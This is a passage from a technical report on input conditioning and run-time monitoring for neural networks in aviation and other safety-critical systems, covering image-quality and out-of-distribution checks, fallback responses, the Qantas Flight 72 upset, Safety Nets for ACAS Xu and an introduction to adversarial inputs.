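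The domain also required clear daylight, no fog or rain, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The researchers could not check the weather or light because their image set had no records of them. Of the 12,212 training images, 36 percent fell outside the cone. Other projects may have similar gaps. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a newer version of the same image set, notes that studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their operational design domain in detail.

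Time of day can be a useful condition. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) reports tests of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A run counted as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture.

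A clock could enforce those hours, but the real causes are light and shadow, which also depend on the season, the weather and the direction of the runway. A clock also cannot detect a dirty lens.

### Image quality

To detect a bad picture, the conditioner has to measure the picture itself. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and entropy. For *N* pixels with grey values *g*ᵢ and average *ḡ*, these are roughly

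brightness = *ḡ* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ

contrast = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)²]

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of pixels at grey level *k*. (For colour images, Cima and colleagues measure brightness on a separate intensity channel.) Very low or high brightness suggests bad exposure. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, from 0 for a uniform frame to 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally.

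All three would be identical for the shuffled runway and the original. A measure of edges, meaning how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, would reveal the shuffling because it depends on how the pixels are arranged. It also helps to detect blur, which softens edges.

An average over the whole frame can hide a local problem, such as a black helicopter against a black background in an otherwise bright picture. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the image into parts and measuring each one.

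Blockage also depends on location. He and colleagues simulated dirt on the lens as a black square and found many positions where it did no harm to the taxiing network. The risk was high near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where the network may have been using the centre line. They designed a monitor that first locates the blocked areas with conventional software. It then adds up the risk,

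*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*o*ⱼ

where *o*ⱼ is 1 if area *j* is blocked and 0 if not, and *w*ⱼ is the danger of a blockage there. Further rules ignore brief blockages and stop darkness from triggering the alarm. This should prevent many false rejections, although He and colleagues give no detection rates. The risk map belongs to one trained network, so engineers would have to measure it again after retraining.

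### What the runway network's pre-processing removes

An image-quality check can only measure what earlier processing leaves in the image. In the 2026 runway design, the camera unit does all the pre-processing, so the conditioner receives only the final 8 by 16 image. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) introduced this small input in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They thought it might make the network less sensitive to small pixel changes, and it made the network quicker to analyse with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The effects on a conditioner described here are inferences from the published steps, not test results.

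Cropping out the sky and the aircraft's nose removes any sign of low cloud or glare above the horizon. It also removes the nose as a fixed landmark that could show whether the camera had shifted in its mount. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour, so a later check cannot detect a colour fault in the camera.

The reduction to 128 boxes removes the most information. Each box covers 256 pixels, but its value depends only on the 16 brightest. A speck of dirt could cover the other 240, almost 94 percent of the box, without changing the value, as long as it was darker than those 16. If the dirt covered the white paint, the value would drop, but the result could look like a worn line.

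Most evidence of random noise disappears too. In an evenly grey box with normally distributed noise, the 16 brightest of 256 pixels average about two standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation is 0.05, noise raises the value of every such box by about 0.1, and this increase varies by only about 0.007 between boxes. The last step then removes the shared increase.

That step replaces each of the 128 values *x*ᵢ with

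*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ − *m* + 0.5

where *m* is their average. Take a daytime picture with 112 boxes of asphalt at 0.55 and 16 boxes of paint at 0.75. The average is 0.575, so the new values are 0.475 and 0.675. A much darker picture, with asphalt at 0.15 and paint at 0.35, has an average of 0.175 and produces exactly the same 128 values. No conditioner placed after this step could tell the two apart.

This matters because the runway network made much larger errors at night. Real night images would usually differ from day images in other ways, such as lamps appearing as bright spots and unlit paint standing out less. A conditioner could test for such patterns, but low contrast could also come from fog or worn paint. Cima and colleagues warn that normalising an out-of-range image only moves the abnormality to another property, which engineers may not be monitoring. A simple solution would be for the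 camera unit to send *m* to the conditioner as a 129th number, so that the conditioner could reject dark frames without changing the network's own input.

### Reconstruction error

Engineers cannot list every property that might go wrong, so some let a second neural network learn what normal images look like. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder *E* compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder *D* tries to rebuild the image from that list. Training on normal images adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt image *x̂* = *D*(*E*(*x*)) as close as possible to the original. In use, the conditioner computes

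*e*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold, which engineers can set from normal images that they kept out of training. An unfamiliar image should have a large error because the autoencoder never learned to compress it.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested an autoencoder on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line while taxiing. The system braked when the reconstruction error was too high, and more than 80 percent of the runs it interrupted would otherwise have failed. That is a good result for one simulated task. Cima and colleagues describe another taxiing system with an autoencoder, but its designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to let safety depend on it.

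A plain image can be easy to rebuild even if the autoencoder has never processed one like it, so a blank frame might pass as normal. Methods that learn only what normal data look like share a more general problem, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate with a single measurement in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and abnormal values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although nearly all values around −2 are normal. A detector that flagged only high values would do better.

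The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal input as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. In this example, the perfect model of normal data reaches about 86 percent and the simple rule about 92. The simple rule can be written only if someone knows in advance in which direction the abnormal values lie.

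### Distance in the network's feature space

The main network already reduces each image to a short list of numbers, called features, in its last hidden layer. A feature check compares this list with the lists from training images. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which also works for sensor readings. For a network that sorts images into classes, the score is the distance to the nearest class average:

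*s*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

Here *z* is the feature list, *μ*_c is its average for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Some other checks use the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example. Others record the lowest and highest value of each feature in groups of training examples, which gives each group a "box" of allowed values, and accept only feature lists that fit inside one of the boxes.

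Features can be a poor guide to whether an image is off-nominal, because training does not require a network to learn differences that are irrelevant to its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 53.7 percent. The last hidden layer of the runway network has eight neurons, which leaves little room for information about anything except position and heading.

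Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a better distance formula would solve only part of the problem. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and abnormal images, which a designer could not do for kinds of abnormal image that are not yet known. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult image set. When they kept only the features that best separated the two groups, detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. However, the best features for detecting one kind of abnormal image made other kinds harder to detect.

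A feature check can run before the main network if it takes its features from a different network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a monitor for self-driving cars that uses CLIP, a large model that relates images to text. The monitor groups known images by their CLIP features and flags any new image that doesn't belong to a group. It doesn't depend on the main network's narrow features, but engineers would also have to assure CLIP, which is a much larger network.

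### Scores computed from the output

The cheapest checks use what the network has already produced. For a classifier, one option is to reject an image when the highest softmax percentage is low, though that percentage can be high for unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the raw class scores *ℓ*ₖ instead:

score(*x*) = log Σ exp(*ℓ*ₖ)

A low energy score suggests an unfamiliar image. Suppose one image gets raw scores of 10 and 5 for two classes, and another gets 3 and −2. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so it gives the leading class 99.3 percent in both cases. The energy score also depends on their size, so it is about 10 for the first image and 3 for the second.

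The energy score still depends only on the classifier's final output. The last layer computes the class scores as *ℓ* = *Wz*, where *z* is the image's feature vector and *W* is a matrix of weights. *CORE* (2026) points out that these scores capture only part of the features. If *Wv* = 0 for some change *v*, then *z* and *z* + *v* produce identical scores, however large *v* is. Checks that use only the output therefore cannot detect an image whose features are unusual only in those directions.

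Li and colleagues tested output scores on 14 image classifiers and found that thresholds accepting 95 percent of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of abnormal ones. A classifier's output may also be uncertain for a normal image, such as a photograph that contains several objects.

The runway network has no classes, so neither softmax nor energy applies to it. A network that outputs measurements needs another signal, such as an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system checks the points for consistency with a method adapted from satellite navigation, and rejects the result if they disagree by more than their uncertainties allow.

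### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured how three checks work together when placed before and after YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway in an image. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the two boxes' combined area. The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images.

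One check enforced the landing cone. Another rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The last was a box check on the detector's internal values. The table gives percentages of all test images.

| Checks in use | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
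| Landing cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Box check on features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the checks caught nearly half of the wrong answers, and each caught errors that the others missed. But to do so, they rejected about 41 percent of all images. Among the images they accepted, 17.7 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with 20.2 percent without any checks.

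The two checks that ran before the detector did little better than chance at picking out the images it got wrong. The image-property check rejected 19.1 percent of the images, and the detector was wrong on about 21 percent of those, almost the same as its overall error rate. It was wrong on about 22 percent of the images rejected by the landing-cone check. The box check was more selective, as the detector was wrong on 38 percent of the images that check rejected. Images from outside the cone are still worth rejecting, because the detector was not designed to work there.

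The image-property limits also seem to have been too narrow for new airports. In the paper's example, each of the four limits excludes 1 percent of familiar images, so the check would reject at most 4 percent of them. In the test, it rejected almost five times that share, probably because the scenery around 22 runways does not represent the scenery around 79 others.

The researchers then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels. The figures are again percentages of all images.

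| Degradation | Detector wrong | Wrong answers rejected by image properties | Correct answers rejected by image properties | Wrong answers rejected by box check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium defocus | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |

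Here the image-property check was far better at catching errors. It rejected every image with medium defocus or heavy noise, while the box check missed most of the errors. One likely reason is that the box check examines the values behind each runway the detector finds, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds none.

With frosted-glass blur, the detector made nearly twice as many errors as on clean images, but the image-property check rejected only 19.4 percent of the pictures, about the same as before. This blur mostly moves pixels around within a small area, which probably leaves the four measurements almost unchanged, as shuffling does for brightness and entropy.

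The check had the opposite problem in heavy fog. It rejected about 95 percent of the images, although the detector was right on 71 percent of them. Dario and colleagues accept such losses for rare conditions, but conclude that the checks reject too many good images overall for use in a safety-critical system. They chose simple checks to illustrate their framework, so better ones may work where these failed.

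### Results from medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison from medicine, where a wrong answer can also cause serious harm. It tested 24 detection methods on 14 sets of images. The networks classified cells under a microscope, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. The abnormal images that were hardest to detect were "near" cases, such as a different type of cancer or unfamiliar surgical instruments. The table gives average results for these near cases. Its last column uses thresholds that accept 95 percent of normal images.

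| Method | AUROC (%) | Abnormal images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 96.1 | 12.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 78.6 | 51.3 |
| Nearest neighbour in feature space | 71.6 | 62.6 |
| Highest softmax percentage | 53.2 | 91.7 |
| Energy score | 48.8 | 92.3 |

Output scores did no better than guessing at recognising off-nominal images. When the surgical network labelled an image as showing a grasper, its average confidence was 79 percent for normal images and 94 percent for unfamiliar images from robotic surgery on pigs. The network had apparently learned to use "grasper" for instruments that did not clearly fit any other class.

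The best result is less impressive than it looks, because the method sets the weight of each layer using examples of both normal and abnormal images, which a designer may not have. It also relies on early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so it easily detects a change of scanner or staining. It did much worse at detecting images of a different type of cancer from the same scanner and laboratory. Gutbrod and colleagues note that simple measurements of image intensity can sometimes match methods that use deeper layers, which is encouraging for checks that run before the network.

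Object detectors also have difficulty with unknown objects that resemble known ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that detectors locate these objects more easily than other unknown objects, but are also more likely to mistake them for known ones. For a landing system, a taxiway could be such an object because, like a runway, it is a long paved strip with a painted centre line.

Results on one type of image may not carry over to another. Gutbrod and colleagues found that output scores tended to outperform feature distances on everyday photographs, the reverse of the medical results. They suggest that medical images vary less and involve fewer classes, which may make the features of normal images easier to separate from the rest. Images from a fixed camera above a runway also vary little, but nobody has shown that the medical ranking applies to them.

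Detection also depends on the network's task. In the surgical videos, most methods could not reliably detect moderate smoke. The smoke was often away from the instruments, so a network trained to recognise instruments recorded little about it. Gutbrod and colleagues expect smoke to have a stronger effect on a network trained to recognise organs, because it could hide the relevant tissue.

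## What should happen to a value that fails the check?

When a conditioner detects an off-nominal value, it can withhold the network's output, replace the value, send the input to a different function, or let the value through with a warning attached. Each response prevents some failures and can cause others.

Take the battery monitor, which has to work from −15 to 55 °C, and suppose that its charge network has training data only from 18 to 45 °C. The temperature sensor reads −12 °C. The aircraft may have stood outside on a winter night, in which case the reading is correct but the network has no data for it. Or the sensor may have a loose connection, and the battery is really at 22 °C. The reading alone does not show which has happened. (The training limits and the other battery figures below are invented for illustration.)

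*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five words that analysts use to look for ways software can fail: omission, commission, early, late and value. An omission is a missing output, a commission is an output that nobody required, and a value failure is a wrong number. A conditioner often prevents one of these failures at the risk of causing another.

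### Six responses to one cold battery

The simplest response is for the monitor to withhold its estimate of the battery's charge and indicate a failure instead. This replaces a possible value failure with an omission, which Fenn and colleagues expect to be easier to detect. But an omission is safe only if somebody acts on it. Maintenance staff could have a rule to recharge the battery whenever the estimate is missing, because a needless recharge is less dangerous than a missed one. If the cold is real, they may have to recharge the battery of every aircraft at the airport on the same morning.

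A milder response is to let the network compute an estimate but mark it with a flag as unreliable. This keeps information that a person might find useful, but every user of the output has to check the flag. If a maintenance program averages a week of estimates and ignores the flags, the unreliable estimates will distort the average.

Clamping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit. For limits *a* and *b*, the new value is

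*x*′ = min(max(*x*, *a*), *b*)

Clamping to a lower limit of 18 °C changes the reading of −12 °C to 18 °C, and would do the same to a reading of 17 °C or −200 °C. The network then receives a plausible but false temperature and computes a plausible charge from it. The fault was visible in the original reading, but no later check on the clamped temperature can detect it.

Suppose the battery really is cold, which lowers the voltage of each cell by 0.2 volts. If the network treats every 0.01 volts as one percentage point of charge, it will underestimate the charge by 20 points. A battery at 45 percent will appear to be at 25 percent, and the monitor will request a needless recharge. If the sensor is faulty and the battery is at 22 °C, a clamped value of 18 °C probably does little harm, but only because the two temperatures happen to be close. Clamping could also hide a serious danger by changing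 an overheating battery's reading from 70 °C to 45 °C. Clamping is reasonable when a reading is outside the limit by less than the sensor's normal error. For anything larger, the conditioner should at least report that it changed the value.

Another option is to use a worst-case value instead of the nearest limit. Fenn and colleagues discuss this for self-driving cars, where a pessimistic figure for tyre grip could replace an uncertain estimate. They point out that engineers must be able to establish the worst case independently. For braking, less grip is clearly worse. The worst temperature for the battery network is harder to identify, because the network's output may not rise or fall steadily with temperature. It would be simpler to override the output and report a charge of 30 percent or less, which triggers a recharge.

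The conditioner could also hold the last good value. This works well for a short interruption, because a battery's temperature changes slowly. If the network can tolerate an error of *e* and the temperature changes no faster than *r*, the longest safe hold is *e*/*r*. With a tolerance of 1 °C and a rate of 2 °C a minute, that is 30 seconds. After 15 minutes at the same rate, the held value could be wrong by 30 °C. If the monitor has just restarted after a night in the cold, its last good value may come from the previous day.

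A second sensor could supply a substitute. If it reads 22 °C, the conditioner needs a third sensor or the recent history to determine which of the two is wrong. If it also reads −12 °C, the battery probably is cold, and a substitute will not help. Redundant sensors can therefore distinguish a fault from a real condition, unless both have the same fault. A substitute could also be calculated, perhaps from the outside air temperature and the recent current, but this adds the risk that the calculation is wrong in unusual conditions.

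If the battery really is at −12 °C, the most useful response is to send the input to another channel that works in the cold, such as a conventional calculation based on the manufacturer's measurements. This calculation may be less accurate than the network is at room temperature, but it has data for −12 °C. If the sensor is faulty, using the calculation is dangerous because it would correct for cold that does not exist and add 20 points to the charge estimate. A warm battery at 28 percent would appear to be at 48 percent, and the monitor would not request the recharge the battery needs.

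| Response | If the battery is at −12 °C | If the sensor is faulty and the battery is at 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | No estimate until the battery warms up | No estimate until someone repairs the sensor |
| Pass on with a flag | Unreliable estimate, harmful if a user ignores the flag | The same |
| Clamp to 18 °C | Charge too low, needless recharge | Nearly correct, but the fault is hidden |
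| Hold the last good value | Wrong if the value predates the cold | Correct for a short time, then doubtful |
| Use a second sensor | Confirms the cold, but the network still has no data for it | Correct temperature, if the conditioner picks the right sensor |
| Use a conventional calculation | Usable estimate | Charge too high, missed recharge |

No response in the table is satisfactory in both columns, so a designer would probably combine several. The conditioner could hold the last value for up to 30 seconds, then compare the readings from the two sensors. If both readings show that the battery is cold, the conventional calculation takes over. If the readings disagree, the monitor withholds its estimate and maintenance staff recharge the battery.

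### Qantas Flight 72

A rule for holding a value also has to specify how the hold ends. An error in such a rule injured at least 119 people on 7 October 2008, when Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, describes how conventional software for filtering sensor data, with no neural network involved, let a false value through.

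The value was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, so the flight control computers lower the nose. The A330 has three units that supply this angle. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second, and if one differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, they stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

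For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values. They used the average of the first two for the angle of attack, because the second and third sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, and the middle value is then wrong even if the left sensor is correct.

To protect this average, the computers ignored both of the first two values if either moved too far from the middle one, and held the last valid result for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average for one sample without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how far it could jump. This worked for a lasting fault, because the computers would already have rejected the faulty unit after one second, and for a single short spike, which would be over before the hold ended.

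On Flight 72, the first unit began sending many short spikes. It flagged nearly all of its faulty inertial data, such as pitch, as invalid, but it sent the false angles of attack as valid. The manufacturer's simulations reproduced the first dive with two spikes. The first spike started a hold, and the second was present when the hold ended 1.2 seconds later. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers accepted an average of about 26 degrees.

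Averaging the false value of 50.6 degrees with a correct one brought the result back into the accepted range, much as clamping would have. An angle above 30 degrees would have made the computers switch to a simpler control mode, which would have disabled one of the two mechanisms that lowered the nose. The limit on sudden changes then prolonged the error, because it applied again after the first sample and let the false value fall only gradually once the spike had ended. The two mechanisms together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

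A unit that keeps producing spikes has many chances to produce one just as a hold ends. If spikes last 0.4 seconds and arrive at random about every 20 seconds, a spike is present 2 percent of the time, so about one hold in 50 would end during a spike, or one every 17 minutes. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from the flight. The real timing varied, and on an earlier flight the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

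The designers added the rule after a test flight in December 1991, when two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one. They considered 1.2 seconds the longest time for which the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring, so they required a fresh value before another hold could begin. Their safety assessment identified a false pitch-down command as a hazard, but listed only the simultaneous failure of two units as a cause. It did not consider repeated spikes from one unit at this interval.

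The same error could occur in a conditioner for a neural network. When a hold ends, the new value should have to pass the same checks as any other, and preferably several samples in a row should pass. If the time limit expires first, the conditioner should move to another response instead of accepting whatever the sensor sends next. It should also count holds, because a sensor that needs many of them is probably faulty even if each interruption is short. However, this count could put a good sensor out of use after a few harmless glitches.

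The manufacturer chose a similar solution. It removed the 1.2-second hold, added checks on whether the three values agreed, and made the computers reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack values oscillated too much. The ATSB advised designers to examine the effect of different inputs in every mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes. Separate tests of the hold and normal operation could both have passed here, because the error was in the transition between them.

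### Switching to a simpler function

A conditioner that sends rejected inputs to another channel uses part of a wider method called run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex function while it runs and switches to a simpler, trusted function when it detects danger. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report written to inform regulators and standards bodies, divides runtime assurance into four parts. The first ensures that the monitor and backup receive valid inputs. The second is the monitor, which may examine the complex function's inputs, outputs or internal computation. The third and fourth are the switch and the backup. An input conditioner can do the work of the first part and some of the monitor's work.

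Military aircraft already use the method to avoid flying into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System warns the pilot when impact is imminent, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and steers to a safe path. The backup does not have to do everything the normal controller does, and in this case it only has to avoid the ground.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes correcting a network's output from switching to a backup. A "shield" can alter an unsafe action that the network proposes, but control should pass to the verified backup when the conditions under which engineers trusted the network no longer hold. A rejected input usually means that those conditions no longer hold, even if the output looks normal.

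Brat and Pai recommend that conditions that disable the complex function should not also disable the monitor or the backup. A battery monitor would not meet this recommendation if its network and conventional calculation both depended on the same temperature sensor. A second copy of the same network is also a poor backup, because it will make the same mistakes. *GURU* cites evidence from nuclear power stations, where the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs.

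*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a single computer that runs neural networks under one operating system and safety-critical functions under another, with a layer of software that isolates them. A monitor switches to a simpler backup when it classifies the networks' behaviour as untrustworthy. In tests, this helped to prevent faults caused by the networks. The isolation protects the backup from a software crash or a cyberattack on the networks' side, but both sides would still stop if the computer failed.

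The backup also has to work from whatever state the system is in when the switch occurs. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that it is correct and safe from any viable state after the monitor detects a violation. The monitor therefore has to act early enough to leave time for recovery. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes one approach, which calculates the states a system could reach over a short period and switches to the backup if any are unsafe. The same survey describes FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose AI models to help devise a fallback when a robot needs one. This could cover situations that no designer planned for, but it is much harder to verify in advance than a fixed backup.

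Switching can also cause problems. If the battery is close to 18 °C and its reading varies by a few tenths of a degree, the conditioner would alternate between the network and the conventional calculation. If the network computes a charge of 33 percent and the calculation gives 28, the recharge signal would keep turning on and off. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the conventional calculation takes over below 18 °C and the network resumes only above 20 °C. Brat and Pai include stable switching among their recommendations.

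Fenn and colleagues also accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false alarms. That is reasonable if the backup is safe to use for long periods. If it is only a limited emergency function, frequent false alarms would leave the system in its least capable state much of the time. They therefore advise designers to estimate how often the backup will be in charge. The battery monitor's backup could be in charge for a few minutes a year in Singapore and for most of the winter in northern Canada.

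Developers still need to check a network that has a trusted backup. Brat and Pai say so because safety depends on the whole system, including unexpected interactions between its parts. They note that this differs from ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard that supports using run-time assurance with functions that have not gone through traditional assurance. Fenn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from current aviation practice. If the monitor and backup meet design assurance level A, the complex function may drop to level C but no lower, and the monitor must correctly detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions. They doubt that this is feasible for neural networks.

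### Dividing the inputs between a network and a table

Designers can also use a second channel for normal inputs that the network is known to handle badly. Fenn and colleagues call this input partitioning, and their example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design uses the positions and movements of two aircraft to look up the best manoeuvre in a table. The raw data behind such tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs more than 4 gigabytes, while recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

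A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed keeping the original entries for those cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes. For each box, a verification program calculates which manoeuvres the network could recommend anywhere inside it and compares them with the table. If the program cannot confirm that they agree, the box goes into a small "safety net" with its original table entries. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the input is not in a stored box.

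Damour and colleagues tested this on 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the time until their closest approach set to zero. The networks in their two best designs matched the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases. The stored entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, and the networks 122 and 218 megabytes.

Unlike the backup in run-time assurance, the table cannot take over if the network fails, because each channel covers only its own part of the inputs. Fenn and colleagues point out that losing either channel means losing the function for that part. They therefore regard the design as equivalent to a single channel for safety purposes, so the network needs the same level of assurance as the whole function. The network's purpose is to save memory and power, and there would be no safety reason to have it if the table could cover every input.

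### Safety Nets and their limits

Christensen and colleagues tested a version that stores individual inputs instead of boxes. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises on horizontal manoeuvres, and VCAS, which advises on vertical ones. They trained 40 networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS, then ran every network on every point in its table. Whenever the recommended manoeuvre was wrong, they stored that input with the correct answer. The combined system is therefore right at every point in the table, and a worse network only makes the list of corrections longer.

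| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Points in all tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the stored answers | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The vertical networks were wrong at only 2.23 percent of points, but the roughly 814,000 corrections take up 99.4 percent of the system's memory. The times are for a desktop processor, and an aircraft computer would probably be slower. It would still have plenty of time, since the real system updates its advice about once a second.

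Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but the two simplified systems have much smaller tables. Storing only the recommended manoeuvre, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both tables would be smaller than the Safety Nets that replace them. Storing the corrections more compactly could shrink the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than its table, but the horizontal networks alone are already larger than the horizontal table. Full versions of ACAS X have far more points, so these results do not settle whether Safety Nets would save memory there.

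The guarantee of correct answers applies only at the points in the table. Real aircraft move continuously, so the system replaces the actual situation with the nearest point before looking up an answer. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced over 360 degrees, they are 9 degrees apart, and the direction used could be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 785 feet to one side at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original tables reduce such errors by interpolating between points, and the box method proves agreement throughout each box. Christensen and colleagues leave a similar guarantee for continuous inputs to future work.

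Rounding to the nearest point also clamps any input beyond the edge of the table. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet a minute, although the standard for the real system allows up to 10,000. Without a separate range check, the system would treat an aircraft climbing at 9,000 feet a minute as if it were climbing at 6,000, and return the answer that is correct for the slower climb. A faulty sensor could cause the same kind of error with a value inside the table's range. A Safety Net therefore still needs an input conditioner in front of it.

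Few other applications have a complete table of correct answers. The battery monitor does not, and the runway network has too many possible inputs to list. Even if each of its 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ possible images.

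## Can input conditioning stop inputs designed to deceive the model?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make a network produce a wrong output. The most studied kind looks like an ordinary image but contains changes too small for a person to notice. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, define the problem for aerospace classifiers. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x*₀ if it assigns the same class to every input *x* that satisfies

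|*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*

If the class at *x*₀ is correct, any *x* within this limit that gets a different class is adversarial. Researchers often set *ε* to 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3 percent. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) tested an unprotected classifier at this limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.78 percent of the original images correctly and none of the altered ones.

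Sensor faults occur regardless of the conditioner's limits, so many produce inputs outside them, but an attacker who knows the limits can choose an input that satisfies them all. For example, a 3 percent change in pixel values can leave every pixel in range and barely affect an image's brightness or contrast.

Random noise of the same size rarely does such damage, because few directions of change are harmful. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, picture the harmful directions around an image as a small cap on a sphere. When they gradually rotated a change from a random direction towards the centre of the cap, the classifier's accuracy usually dropped abruptly. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, if the cap contained every direction with a correlation above 0.1 with the worst one, a random change would fall inside it about once in 70 million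 tries. An attacker can search for the cap, so passing even millions of tests with random noise is little evidence that a model can resist attacks.

### Removing fine detail

The simplest defences remove fine detail from the input, which can also remove an attacker's small changes. The conditioner might round pixels to fewer grey levels, blur the picture or compress it as a JPEG. Suppose it merges 256 grey levels into 8 bands of 32. If an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 108, it stays in the band from 96 to 127 and the change disappears. But a change from 124 to 132 crosses into the next band, so a difference of 8 levels becomes one of 32. About half of all pixel values are close enough to a boundary for a change of 8 levels to cross it. Rounding can therefore stop attacks designed without it in mind but fail when the attacker chooses changes that cross boundaries.

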